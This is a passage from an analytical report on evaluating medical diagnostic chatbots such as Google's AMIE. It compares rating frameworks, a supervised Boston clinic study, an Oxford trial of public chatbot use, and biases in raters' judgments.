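Tu and colleagues report that the actors wrote about as many words to the PCPs as to AMIE, over a similar number of turns. AMIE's messages were longer than the PCPs'.

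However, the swap could have missed a modest difference between the two sets of transcripts, because its auto-rater was not very sensitive. The auto-rater was Med-PaLM 2, a Google model for answering medical questions, which marked each diagnosis as matching the answer key or not. AMIE's lead over the PCPs in naming the correct diagnosis was significant at every list length by the specialists' scores, but by the auto-rater's scores it was significant only when at least the first four diagnoses counted.

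It also matters that AMIE was the one reading the transcripts, because a strong diagnostician may be able to reach the right diagnosis despite gaps in a history that would mislead a weaker one. Asking PCPs to diagnose from AMIE's transcripts would show whether its interviews are more useful to a human reader.

If the interviews really were about equally informative, the specialists must have been responding to something else, possibly thoroughness. PACES has separate axes for family history, medication and the systems review (a run through symptoms in the rest of the body), so an interviewer who covers them all can score well even if the answers don't change the diagnosis. This thoroughness may still help the patient. For example, knowing about a penicillin allergy doesn't help a doctor recognize pneumonia, but it affects which antibiotic is safe.

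An interviewer's manner could also explain a high rating for "gathering information" in PCCBP. The behaviors listed under that heading include letting patients finish their answers, asking for their own view of the problem, exploring the full effect of the illness, and summarizing. An interviewer could do all of this and learn the same medical facts as a brusque colleague. The high rating would still be correct, because PCCBP defines gathering information more broadly than collecting evidence for a diagnosis.

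The specialists may also have formed a general impression that influenced their scores across the axes. They had the answer key and could see each side's diagnoses, so AMIE's greater accuracy may have led them to rate its questions more highly. *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, a survey of people caring for children, offers some evidence that raters find similar qualities hard to separate. Its designers began with more than 20 dimensions from earlier research. In a pilot with 40 caregivers, scores on several dimensions were so closely correlated that they treated those dimensions as redundant. Trust overlapped with credibility, for example, and style with readability. Specialists may draw finer distinctions than caregivers, but if AMIE's axes overlap in a similar way, its lead on 30 of them amounts to far fewer than 30 separate findings.

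The ratings probably reflect how completely and considerately AMIE asked its questions, and perhaps how good its answers were. They are weak evidence that it uncovered more diagnostic information. Researchers could test that by listing the relevant facts in each scenario, counting how many each interviewer uncovered, and checking whether interviews with higher counts received higher ratings.

### Rating forms in other studies

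Most researchers who ask people to rate medical language models use simpler forms than these. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026), published in August, reviewed 71 studies of tasks such as answering medical questions, supporting clinical decisions and educating patients. All but one of the studies included ChatGPT.

Researchers usually made their own rating scales. Twenty-three studies used scoring rules written specifically for that study. Twenty-four used five-point scales, and others used scales with three, four, six, ten or twelve points. Only two studies relied solely on validated instruments, which are standardized questionnaires that other researchers have already tested. A few more combined such a questionnaire with a scale of their own.

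A questionnaire validated for one use may not suit another. DISCERN, one of the best known, dates from 1998 and helps people judge written information about treatment choices. A high DISCERN score for a chatbot's answer would be little evidence that the chatbot had asked the right questions first. Similarly, PACES has long been used to examine doctors, but the AMIE version, which uses five-point scales to rate chat transcripts, is new and its validity needs separate testing.

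Five of the 71 studies did not define the qualities they rated. Even when researchers gave definitions, the same word could mean different things. Yang and colleagues had to classify "usefulness" as relevance in some studies, completeness in others and clarity in others still. Two systems that both score 4 out of 5 for usefulness may therefore have been rated on different qualities.

Raters were often poorly matched to the questions. In 51 of the studies, all the raters were clinicians from a single specialty. Only nine mixed clinicians with others, such as patients, students or researchers. Yet 27 studies rated whether the answers were understandable, and in some, clinicians scored empathy or suitability for patients. A cardiologist who has used the word "angina" for twenty years may not notice that a patient might not know it. In the AMIE study, specialists also scored empathy, but so did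 the actors who took part in the conversations, so readers can compare the two sets of scores.

Yang and colleagues recommend breaking broad qualities into specific items, describing every point on the scale with an example, and letting raters practice before they start. PACES, as adapted for AMIE, only partly follows these recommendations. Its items are fairly specific and the specialists had example ratings, but the three middle scores have no descriptions of their own.

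### The QUEST framework

*A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) proposes QUEST to make such evaluations more consistent, drawing on a review of 142 earlier studies. QUEST is named after the initials of its five principles: quality of information, understanding (which includes reasoning), expression style, safety, and trust. The paper lists 17 dimensions under these principles, most of them with a definition and a sample question. For instance, clarity and empathy come under expression style, and fabrication comes under safety.

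QUEST also sets out a procedure. A team first defines what the system is for and who will use it, picks the relevant dimensions, writes guidelines and trains the raters. The raters then score the system's output independently. If they disagree too much, the team revises the guidelines, retrains the raters and has them score again. Once they agree closely enough, the team takes the mean or median score for each dimension and compares the results with automatic metrics.

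For tools that support clinical decisions, Tam and colleagues recommend at least 130 samples and six raters, though one of their worked examples gives the minimum as seven raters. For medical education, they suggest 100 samples and four raters. Many teams would have to increase both numbers substantially, since the median decision-support study in the review had two raters and 22 samples. But the recommended sample sizes come from the upper end of what earlier researchers had used, not from a calculation of how many cases it takes to detect a difference that matters, so a team comparing two similar systems could need many more.

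QUEST has a larger gap for diagnostic dialogue because its dimensions describe the quality of a response to a user's query, and none covers how well a system questions the user. Raters could use it to credit AMIE's explanation of angina but would have no obvious place to record that AMIE never asked about the effect of rest. PACES and PCCBP both have axes for questioning. Tam and colleagues call QUEST a starting point and encourage researchers to combine it with more specific frameworks, which a team evaluating a diagnostic interview would have to do.

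Researchers have used all or part of QUEST mostly to rate written answers to medical questions, and rarely in the same way twice. In *Four general‐purpose large language models*, which compared answers about knee replacement, three surgeons scored 13 of QUEST's dimensions from 1 to 5. *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility*, on stress injuries to bone, used seven dimensions. In *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts*, three physiotherapists gave one score for each of QUEST's five principles. *Evaluating the Performance of State-of-the-Art Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, on preventing surgical infections, used three dimensions for closed questions and eight for open ones.

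Some of this variation follows Tam and colleagues' advice to fit the dimensions to the task, but two "QUEST scores" may not be comparable, especially once the dimensions are combined. The knee replacement study averaged all 13 into a final score. A reply rated 5 on twelve dimensions and 1 on harm would average about 4.7, a high score for a reply that could injure someone. *Promising performance of locally deployed large language models*, a study of patients' questions after orthopedic surgery, mixed five-point items with yes-or-no items and converted both to a scale from 0 to 1. One step on a five-point item then changes its score by 0.25, while a different answer on a yes-or-no item changes its score by 1.

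Clinicians did the rating in nearly all of these studies. An exception is *Patients prefer ChatGPT to institutional websites for questions on radiation-based imaging exams*, in which patients rated their satisfaction, comprehension and trust, and how reassuring each answer was. Patients are the right people to ask about all four. Reassurance is not one of QUEST's 17 dimensions, and a high score for it is not always a good sign. For example, the PCP's advice to Patricia Wilson to go to the emergency room only if the pain came back may well have been more reassuring than AMIE's advice.

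## Evaluation with real patients and ordinary users

Unlike actors, real patients have symptoms and must decide what to do after the chat. They may also forget things, type slowly, or want to discuss something other than the complaint they booked for. Brodeur and colleagues tested AMIE with people who had appointments at a Boston clinic, and most rated it well. In February, the University of Oxford (2026) announced the results of a randomized trial in which members of the public used general-purpose chatbots to work through medical scenarios. Most failed to name the right condition. The two results are compatible because the Boston study recorded what patients thought of their conversations, while the Oxford trial tested what people concluded from theirs.

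### How the Boston study worked

Between April and November 2025, Brodeur and colleagues recruited adults who had booked an urgent care visit at a large primary care practice belonging to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The first ten patients formed a pilot. The researchers then paused recruitment to review all the data, including the transcripts, and resumed without changing the protocol.

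Each patient chatted with AMIE by text on a computer, up to five days before the appointment. A physician watched the whole conversation through a shared screen on a video call, with camera and microphone off. The physician had to stop the chat if someone seemed at risk of harm, it badly distressed the patient, it could lead to clinical harm, or the patient asked to stop. When the chat ended, the same physician spoke to the patient, dealt with any concerns and corrected AMIE's mistakes. The patient filled in the questionnaire about AMIE only after this discussion.

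A different doctor saw the patient at the appointment and was supposed to receive the transcript and a summary beforehand. Eight weeks later, three internists who had not seen AMIE's diagnoses reviewed each patient's records, including later test results and specialists' notes, and settled on a final diagnosis.

Of the 114 patients who started, 100 finished the conversation. Seven dropped out because of technical trouble or departures from the protocol, and five because the system failed. The other two were excluded because they had booked for one complaint but wanted to discuss another that the study didn't cover, related to pregnancy in one case and mental health in the other. Patient-actors never switch complaints like this because the scenario fixes the reason for the visit.

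Two more patients missed their appointments. One had recovered, and the other was outside Massachusetts, so state law ruled out the planned video visit. The researchers analyzed the remaining 98.

### What the supervisors caught

Supervisors did not stop any of the 100 conversations, which is reassuring, but 100 is too few to rule out rare dangers. If 3% of such conversations needed to be stopped, a set of 100 would still include none of them about one time in twenty.

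Supervisors handled smaller problems by speaking to the patient instead of stopping the chat. The March preprint lists three such occasions. One supervisor asked about further symptoms to rule out an emergency, and another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE, which had described a past operation as upcoming.

*The Lancet* published the peer-reviewed version in October, with a higher count than the preprint. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that AMIE made something up in one conversation and that clinical information was added in five. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) puts the total at "as many as six" chats, up to twice the preprint's number. The total would be six if no chat had both problems.

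A rate of six in 98 is low for a system talking to patients it has never met, but the study can't show what would have happened to those six without a doctor on the call. A patient who doesn't know when to go to the emergency room may be fine for months before suffering serious harm. Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the UK's Royal College of General Practitioners, told Hits Radio that the study cannot establish how safe the approach would be without a doctor's oversight. The researchers agree that their evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management".

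Other teams have supervised less closely. Brodeur and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the French company Alan, whose replies a physician must rate within 15 minutes. This is far easier to staff than live supervision, but a patient may read a bad reply and act on it before the physician rates it.

According to Hits Radio, AMIE included cancer among the possible diagnoses in one of the Boston conversations, the patient became anxious, and a doctor later rated the conversation "somewhat harmful". The conversation had not met any of the criteria for stopping it, and top-k accuracy does not measure this kind of harm.

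### Patients gave lower ratings than clinicians

Patients and clinicians both scored AMIE on the four PACES axes that actors had scored in the staged studies. Brodeur and colleagues report that the median rating from three clinicians was the top score for addressing the patient's concerns in all 98 conversations, for confirming understanding in 96, for maintaining welfare in 96 and for empathy in 92.

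Patients rated AMIE lower on all four, though most of their ratings were still favorable. They also tended to give lower scores than the actors in earlier AMIE studies.

The clinicians' scores are too high to be very informative. If every conversation got full marks for addressing concerns, that includes the one that left a patient anxious about cancer, perhaps because the fear did not show in the transcript. The researchers suggest that clinicians may also have scored generously because they know how often routine history-taking goes wrong. Studies have found that physicians interrupt patients within seconds and miss important parts of the history, so a complete, unhurried interview may seem exceptional to them. Patients are more likely to compare the interview with what they hoped for.

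The true gap could be even larger. Patients answered the questionnaire after a physician had cleared up their worries and corrected AMIE's errors, so some of the credit they gave AMIE may belong to the physician. They also knew someone was watching, and the researchers warn that this may have inflated their ratings.

Patients were most doubtful about trust. Fewer than half agreed that AMIE would keep their information confidential, or that it seemed honest and trustworthy. Few disagreed, and an unusually large share chose the neutral answer. A neutral answer seems reasonable for the confidentiality question, because patients can't tell from a chat where the transcript goes afterwards. The actors had given better scores for trust, but the medical histories they disclosed were fictional.

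On four other items, more than a fifth of patients said that they could not rate AMIE or that the question did not apply. These items included whether AMIE had involved them in treatment decisions and whether its treatment plan was appropriate. The researchers had told AMIE to leave treatment to the doctor, so some of the form's questions covered things it was not supposed to do.

Patients also completed a questionnaire on attitudes to AI before the chat, after it, and after the appointment. Their attitudes improved significantly after the chat and stayed at the new level. Most of the statements on the questionnaire concern AI in general, such as whether it is dangerous or makes many errors. One pleasant conversation is weak evidence on either point, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that patients were judging AI more accurately.

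### What the interviews added

Twenty patients agreed to an interview. Several worried about data privacy and wanted to know how AMIE's information reached their doctor, which helps explain the neutral scores on confidentiality. Others found AMIE less intimidating than a clinician and liked its plain language. Many had used the chat to organize their thoughts before a short appointment, a benefit the rating forms did not cover. They were comfortable with AMIE for ordinary primary care problems but not for emergencies.

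The researchers had planned to hold these interviews after the appointment, so that patients could describe how the chat had affected the visit. Too many patients dropped out before then, so the researchers held later interviews straight after the chat. Those patients could say only what they expected from the visit. The group was also small and unrepresentative (80% were women).

The five supervisors who gave interviews noticed problems that had not led them to intervene. Older patients often took a long time, partly because they typed slowly and had long medication lists. The supervisors also said that AMIE might encourage health anxiety by taking every worry seriously, and that doctors might settle on its diagnoses too early. They called these risks hypothetical, but the patient who became anxious about cancer is a mild example of the first.

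Doctors who had seen the patients were mostly positive. The ten with the most study patients described spending less time collecting facts and more time checking them and discussing what to do. They compared AMIE's summaries to the work of a third-year medical student. Some found it inefficient to receive the transcript at a different time from the rest of their preparation, because they had to review the same patient twice.

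The survey of doctors is less complete than the interviews. Doctors returned it for only 60 of the 98 visits, and in 16 of those they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary. For the other 44 visits, they found AMIE helpful in preparing for 33 (75%) and thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did in 57%. Doctors therefore reported that AMIE helped in about a third of all visits. For most of the rest, we don't know whether it helped because the doctor didn't return the survey or hadn't read the material.

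### Checking the diagnoses against medical records

The 90% figure counts a case as a success if the right diagnosis appears anywhere on AMIE's list. AMIE's first diagnosis matched the final one in only 55 of 98 cases (56%). In another 33 cases, the right diagnosis was further down the list, where a patient reading alone would have had no sure way to identify it.

The reference diagnoses are also less reliable than in a staged study. In 35 cases, the final diagnosis was what the doctor at the appointment had presumed, with no test or specialist to confirm it. The doctor had often read AMIE's list before making the diagnosis. If the list influenced the doctor, AMIE was scored partly against its own suggestions. Accuracy was somewhat higher in the cases without a diagnostic test, as expected if the list influenced doctors. But the difference was not significant, and easy complaints may need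 fewer tests.

Brodeur and colleagues also recorded a management plan from AMIE for every patient but didn't show it to the patient or the doctor. Clinicians, some of whom had supervised other patients' chats, then compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with the doctors' without being told which was which. They judged the two lists of diagnoses equally good in 67 cases, preferred the doctor's in 18 and preferred AMIE's in 13. For the plans, they preferred the doctor's in 26 cases and AMIE's in 25. The doctors' plans scored better on cost and practicality, with 91 getting the top score for practicality, compared with 73 of AMIE's.

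AMIE had clearly beaten the doctors in the staged studies. Here the doctors worked in their normal way, seeing the patient in person or on video, with access to the medical record and the option of a physical examination, while AMIE had only the chat. Coming so close with so much less information is to AMIE's credit, and it also supports the suspicion that text chat had held the doctors back in the earlier comparisons. The doctors could also read AMIE's interview before making their own diagnosis. Their lists of diagnoses may have benefited from it, and the comparison can't show how well the same doctors would have done without it.

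The researchers switched to a faster version of the underlying model midway through the study. They also examined AMIE's internal notes, using an auto-rater to score its working diagnoses after every turn. In conversations that ended with the correct diagnosis ranked first, accuracy rose as AMIE asked more questions, while in the others it ended about where it had started. AMIE's stated confidence rose in both groups, so a patient or doctor could not have used it to tell which conversations had gone wrong.

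### What the clinic study could not test

Every patient in the study used AMIE, so there was no comparison group that filled in an ordinary intake form, wrote down their symptoms before the visit, or did nothing beforehand. AMIE may have helped patients organize their thoughts, but spending ten minutes writing notes might have done the same. The lack of a comparison group matters most for claims about the visit itself. Google's announcement, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), bases its headline on this part of the evidence. Doctors said in interviews that they built rapport more quickly, but they were recalling visits that they knew had followed a chat with AMIE, and they had no comparable set of visits without one. Google's parent company also funded the study.

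The entry requirements excluded many of the patients who might have struggled. Participants needed English as their primary language in the clinic's records, an account on its online portal, and a laptop or desktop computer, because the supervision did not work on a phone. In simulated tests for the first *Nature* study, AMIE's accuracy fell most with patients whose English was poor, and the Boston study could not show whether this also happens with real patients. People over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent care visits over the same period, but only 39% of patients in the study said they were 50 or older.

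Clinic staff had also screened out anyone who needed emergency care. No patient went on to an emergency department, so the study doesn't show whether AMIE would recognize a real heart attack and send the patient to the right place. Patricia Wilson's case tested this in the staged consultations. Although those consultations are artificial, they provide the better evidence on emergencies for now, because it would be unethical to wait and see whether a chatbot recognizes a clot in a real patient.

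Self-selection may also have biased the ratings. The 100 patients who completed a conversation equaled about 7% of the 1,452 urgent care visits the clinic scheduled during the study. They volunteered to talk to an AI about their health for $25, later raised to $50, and interviewees said they were curious about the technology. People who distrust chatbots, or who were too ill or too busy to use one, probably stayed away, and their ratings might have been lower. Recruiting more volunteers in the same way would make the averages more precise but would not correct this bias.

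### The Oxford trial

According to Particle News' *New studies find medical chatbots fail patients and repeat false claims*, the Oxford trial randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK either to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could consult any source. Participants read a medical scenario and had to name the conditions that might explain it and choose the right level of care, or "disposition", such as looking after oneself at home or calling an ambulance.

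These participants fall between actors and patients. Their illnesses were invented, so they felt no pain or fear. But they had no clinical training and, unlike the actors in the AMIE studies, did not know which details a doctor would want.

The researchers also gave each scenario directly to the models. The Doctor, the magazine of the British Medical Association, reports both sets of results:

| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
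|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | At most 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People in the control group were more likely than chatbot users to identify the right condition. Chatbot users were also no better than the control group at choosing the level of care.

The two columns need different explanations. Adding a person cut the success rate for identifying conditions by about 60 percentage points, so the models had the medical knowledge but it was lost in the conversation. The success rate for the level of care fell by only about 12 points. The models were already wrong in more than four out of ten cases when given the whole scenario, so even a perfect conversation would have left many people with bad advice.

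### Where the conversations broke down

A chatbot can help someone name a condition only if the person supplies the important facts, the model interprets them correctly, and the person accepts the right suggestion. As an invented example, suppose 60% of people supply the important facts, the model then suggests the right condition 95% of the time, and 60% of the people who receive that suggestion accept it. The overall success rate is 0.60 × 0.95 × 0.60, or about 34%, so a model that is nearly always right can produce a result like Oxford's. Making the model perfect would raise the rate only to 36%, while getting 90% of people to supply the important facts would raise it to 51%.

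The transcripts contain failures at each of these points. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reports that about half of the mistakes seemed to happen because participants left out relevant symptoms or gave too little detail. The University of Oxford notes that people often did not know what information the model needed. Digital Health Insights adds that some gave new facts partway through the conversation, which could change the model's answer.

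Some models also made mistakes, giving false information or focusing on an irrelevant term, and users only sometimes managed to correct them. Particle News mentions two people who described similar symptoms of a brain bleed and received opposite advice. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, published by the American Academy of Family Physicians, reports that small differences in wording often had large effects. A score based on one fixed description of each case would not measure these effects.

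Participants did not always include the chatbot's correct suggestions in their final answers. Its replies often mixed good and poor recommendations, and some participants dismissed a condition it had raised. The Boston patients also got a list of possibilities, but they had an appointment within days with a doctor who could narrow it down.

The Star describes the missing information as user error, but blaming the user seems wrong for a diagnostic dialogue system. A doctor who failed to ask the woman with chest pain about her long flight could hardly blame her for not mentioning it. The AAFP article likewise concludes that chatbots need to get much better at asking for facts that patients don't know are relevant.

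The Oxford result applies only partly to AMIE because the Oxford participants used general-purpose chatbots and had to lead the conversation themselves, whereas AMIE's developers built it to conduct the interview. AMIE may well avoid many of the omissions, but the Boston study did not test whether its patients came away with a correct understanding.

### Newer models and simulated users

All three models in the trial are now old. OpenAI told The Star that it had phased out its model from the trial and that its current models were significantly better at health questions, citing internal data on hallucinations and on errors in urgent situations. That claim is plausible, and better models could certainly improve on the 56% score for level of care. More medical knowledge could hardly improve the naming of conditions, because the old models already scored 94.9% alone. Any large improvement there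 would have to come from how a newer model questions people and explains its answer. OpenAI's figures count the models' mistakes, so they don't show whether people using those models make better decisions. Repeating the trial with the same scenarios and a current model would show whether they do.

The models' own scores did not predict the Oxford result. Testing with AI-simulated patients adds a conversation, but BMJ Future Health (2026) reports that chatbots are much better at reaching the correct diagnosis with simulated patients than with real people. It attributes the gap to real patients leaving out relevant symptoms at the start and adding distracting ones, because they can't tell which are which. A language model playing a patient has been trained on a great deal of medical text, and it may describe an illness as a textbook would even when told not to. Adam Mahdi, one of the Oxford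 researchers, said of the field, "We haven't been measuring what matters" (quoted by Saey in *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*). He plans further studies in other languages and over longer periods.

Simulated patients can still help find faults. If a system fails with a cooperative simulated patient, it will probably fail with a confused real one. Passing is much weaker evidence of how the system will perform with real patients, because the simulation leaves out the part of the task that people in the Oxford trial found hardest.

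### Satisfaction, understanding, action and health

A patient can like a conversation, misunderstand it, ignore its advice and recover anyway. Each of these needs its own measure. If Patricia Wilson were a real patient, they would look like this:

| Measure | What success would mean for her | Where researchers have measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | She found the system polite and would use it again | The Boston study, by questionnaire and interview |
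| Understanding | She can say that her heart may be the cause and that she needs care now | The Oxford trial, with invented illnesses |
| Action | She goes to the emergency department that day | The Boston study, in part, through attendance and doctors' own reports |
| Health outcome | She suffers less damage to her heart than she otherwise would have | Neither study |

The Boston researchers asked patients whether AMIE had confirmed their understanding. The answers are ratings of AMIE's behavior, and a patient who has misunderstood may still sincerely give it full marks. The researchers used the eight-week review of records to find out what had been wrong with the patients, not whether AMIE had made them any better.

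The Oxford trial comes closer to measuring what people would do, because it asks which level of care they would choose. But the illness is imaginary, so the choice has no consequences for them. A real patient has to find childcare, pay for the visit or admit to being frightened, and may decide to wait until morning.

*Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Xi, 2026) describes a study by Cotte and colleagues that followed users of an AI symptom-assessment platform and compared the care they intended to seek with the care they later received. Users became less uncertain and used health services more appropriately. These results are more encouraging than those of the Oxford trial, possibly because symptom checkers typically ask the questions, so users don't have to guess what is relevant. However, "appropriate" is a judgment about the decision, and a sensible decision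 can still be followed by a bad result.

Brodeur and colleagues cite research in which patients gave their history to a language model before seeing a specialist, which made consultations more efficient and made people feel their care was better coordinated. A shorter consultation frees time for other patients, but it benefits the patient being seen only if the doctor didn't save the time by relying on an incomplete history.

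Health outcomes are much harder to measure because serious harm is rare in primary care. If 2% of patients came to harm under usual care and a system lowered that to 1%, a randomized trial would need about 2,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Boston study had 98 patients in total, and a physician watched every conversation. A trial large enough to detect changes in health would need lighter supervision, which researchers would first have to show was safe.

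## Biases in raters' judgments

A trial that measured health outcomes would need thousands of patients, so most evidence about how diagnostic dialogue systems treat people will keep coming from ratings. A bias in these ratings distorts a comparison only if it affects one side more than the other. When raters compare AMIE with a doctor, a rater who gives everyone an extra point has little effect on the result, but one who gives an extra point for long replies favors AMIE, because AMIE writes longer replies.

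### Lenient and severe examiners

Medical examiners call severe markers "hawks" and lenient ones "doves". *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency* (McManus, Thompson and Mollon, 2006) measured the difference between them using marks from PACES, the British exam that supplied many of AMIE's axes. Each candidate meets several examiners and each examiner marks many candidates, so a statistical model can estimate the candidates' ability and the examiners' severity together. Candidates accounted for 87% of the systematic variation in marks and stations for 1%. Examiners accounted for the other 12%, so the choice of examiner could decide the result for a candidate near the pass mark.

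The crossover design of the 2025 AMIE study handles differences in raters' leniency well. Each actor talked to both AMIE and a primary care physician in the same scenario, and the same three specialists scored both consultations. If a lenient rater adds half a point to both scores, the difference between them stays the same.

Leniency can hide a difference between two consultations at the top of the scale, even when the same rater scores both. Suppose AMIE's consultation deserves a 5 out of 5 and the primary care physician's deserves a 4. A lenient rater who marks one point too high gives both a 5, because the scale goes no higher.

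The Boston clinic study had no second conversation to compare with each of AMIE's, so leniency could affect the conversation scores directly. The clinicians gave AMIE top marks almost everywhere. The interviews may have been excellent or the clinicians lenient, and the scores alone aren't enough to determine which. Researchers could test this by including a few transcripts with deliberate faults, such as a missed allergy or a worry that the interviewer brushes aside. If those also got full marks, AMIE's high scores would be weak evidence that its interviews were good.

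### Contrast with the previous consultation

Raters also judge a performance against those they have just seen. Yeates, O'Neill and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Effect of Exposure to Good vs Poor Medical Trainee Performance*. They randomly assigned senior doctors to watch videos of either good or poor trainees, then showed both groups the same borderline performances. On a six-point scale, the doctors who had watched good trainees scored the borderline performances about two-thirds of a point lower than the other group did.

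It is tempting to think that random order removes this effect, but it doesn't. Suppose AMIE deserves a 4 and the PCP a 3, and contrast moves the second score 0.3 points away from the first:

| Order in which the rater reads | AMIE's score | PCP's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast effect | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| AMIE, then PCP | 4.0 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| PCP, then AMIE | 4.3 | 3.0 | 1.3 |

Contrast widens the gap by 0.3 in either order, so averaging over the two orders still leaves the gap too large. This can exaggerate a small lead, but it can't turn a tie into a win or reverse a result.

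Randomizing the order removes the effect of a steady drift in scoring. Suppose AMIE's true lead over the PCP is 1.0 point, and tired raters score whatever they read second 0.3 points lower. The measured lead is then 1.3 when AMIE comes first and 0.7 when the PCP does, which averages to the correct 1.0.

Researchers can avoid contrast effects by giving each rater only one consultation from each scenario. Different raters would then score AMIE and the PCP, so differences between strict and lenient raters (hawks and doves) would again affect the comparison, and the study would need more raters to average them out. Researchers could also keep the paired design and check whether the gap between AMIE's and the PCP's scores shrinks when they count only the consultation each rater read first in each pair.

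Contrast may matter more when a study has several versions of the same system. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared AMIE by video, AMIE by text, and PCPs by video in 100 staged scenarios. A single clinician rated all three consultations in a scenario, in random order, so the PCP would have come right after two AMIE consultations in about a third of scenarios.

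### Length and polish

Tu and colleagues acknowledge that AMIE's replies were longer and more structured than the doctors', and that this may partly explain its higher scores for empathy. They suggest that a long, orderly reply may give the impression that the writer spent more time on it. Patients tend to be more satisfied when a doctor spends more time with them. But length is a poor sign of effort from a language model, which can produce several paragraphs in seconds.

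A crossover design offers no protection here. AMIE's replies are longer whether the rater reads them first or second.

In an earlier study, *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023), health professionals rated a physician's reply and ChatGPT's reply to each of 195 medical questions posted on Reddit. ChatGPT's replies averaged 211 words, about four times the physicians' average of 52. The raters found ChatGPT's replies empathetic or very empathetic in 45% of evaluations, compared with 5% for the physicians' replies. Longer replies by physicians scored higher for empathy, but still lower than ChatGPT's.

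That pattern suggests length explains only some of the gap. The comparison is confounded, because a physician who writes three paragraphs to a stranger may also care more than one who writes a line. It also covers only single replies, while a consultation gives the interviewer many chances to be brief or long-winded.

It is harder to say how much of the length effect is bias. Sixty extra words from AMIE deserve a higher score if they explain to a frightened patient what a blood clot in the lung is and how doctors test for one, but not if they repeat what the patient just typed. Statistically adjusting the ratings for word count treats both cases alike, so it may remove real differences in quality along with the bias.

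An experiment could test whether length alone raises empathy scores. Researchers would write two versions of each reply with the same facts, questions and expressions of sympathy, then pad one with words that add nothing. Any rise in the empathy score for the padded version would be bias. A simpler option is to set the same word limit for AMIE and the doctors, though this tests AMIE in a form that its developers might never release.

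The video study offers a partial check, because the consultations were almost equally long, averaging 8.9 minutes for AMIE and 9.3 for the PCPs. Nagda and colleagues found no significant difference in how the actors rated the two for empathy. The actors leaned towards the PCPs on building rapport and partnership, though not significantly, and preferred AMIE for assessing and explaining the condition. In the 2025 text study, the actors had preferred AMIE on nearly everything.

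This fits the idea that length had helped AMIE in text, but much else changed too. The doctors could speak and were working in a more familiar medium, and AMIE ran on newer models. Equal time also doesn't mean an equal number of words, since AMIE sometimes went silent while it processed what the actor had said. One actor still described AMIE as unhurried and said "I did not feel rushed", so an interviewer can apparently seem unhurried without taking more time.

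### One good quality raising the other scores

A halo effect occurs when a rater's overall impression, or a strong impression of one quality, influences the scores they give for other qualities. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named it in 1920 after studying army officers' ratings of their men. The ratings for physique, intelligence, leadership and character were correlated far more strongly than Thorndike thought the qualities themselves could be.

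The specialists in the 2025 AMIE study were open to this effect, because they could see each side's diagnoses while they scored the conversations.

A halo effect could explain the clinicians' empathy ratings in the video study. The clinicians who rated the recordings scored AMIE higher than the PCPs for empathy, 82% to 71% of the maximum. They also had each side's written diagnoses and plans, and AMIE's first diagnosis was correct in 91% of cases, compared with 77% for the PCPs. The actors, who rated the consultation straight after taking part in it, gave empathy scores that did not differ significantly between AMIE and the PCPs. Perhaps AMIE's better diagnoses raised the clinicians' opinion of its manner. But it may also be that clinicians give credit for well-phrased sympathy, while actors notice whether the voice sounded sincere.

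Having the same person rate both sides does not cancel the halo effect, because the more accurate side benefits more from it. The best remedy is to separate the tasks. Raters can score the conversation before they see the diagnoses, or one group can score the conversation and another the diagnoses. This takes more rater time, and it can't prevent a halo effect that begins in the conversation, when AMIE tells the patient what it thinks is wrong.

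Narrower questions also help, because a rater's general liking for the interviewer has less influence on judging whether a patient was told which symptoms need emergency care than on rating empathy on a five-point scale. Nagda and colleagues gave each scenario its own 20-point checklist, with a full point, half a point or nothing for each item. However, checklists can again favor interviewers who say more, since mentioning more things usually ticks more boxes. On these checklists, AMIE scored 85% for communication and the PCPs 68%, a wider gap than on the general empathy scale.

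### When style reveals the interviewer

Blinding means hiding from raters whether a person or an AI produced what they judge. Tu and colleagues describe their study as double-blind because neither the actors nor the specialists were told whether AMIE or a doctor had conducted each consultation. But raters can still recognize an AI if its writing is distinctive, and AMIE's long, tidy replies looked quite unlike those of a doctor typing under time pressure.

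The raters also had time to learn to recognize the AI. The 33 specialists made 954 assessments, so each read about 29 transcripts on average, in pairs from the same scenario. Each of the 20 actors held about 16 conversations. A specialist who identified the AI in the second pair could use that knowledge when rating the later pairs.

Nobody knows how many of the actors guessed whether they were talking to AMIE or a PCP, because the researchers didn't ask them. Peter Szolovits, one of the referees, wrote in the *Peer Review File* that the researchers had "missed an opportunity, in the spirit of Turing". The question would have taken a few seconds per conversation. But Szolovits raised it in the second round of review, after the consultations were over, and an actor asked months later could hardly have remembered each one.

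Blinding was even harder in the video study. AMIE had no face on the screen, so the researchers asked the doctors to turn off their cameras, but AMIE's synthetic voice still sounded different from the doctors' voices. The actors heard it live and the clinicians heard it on the recordings. Nagda and colleagues call the study partially blinded and accept that turning off the cameras may have made it harder for doctors to build rapport.

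### Why researchers can't simply rewrite the conversation

One way to reduce bias from differences in style is to rewrite the responses being compared in the same style before anyone rates them. This works for some material, such as lists of diagnoses, whose meaning changes little with typeface or word order. It is less suitable for conversations, because the wording is a large part of what raters are supposed to judge.

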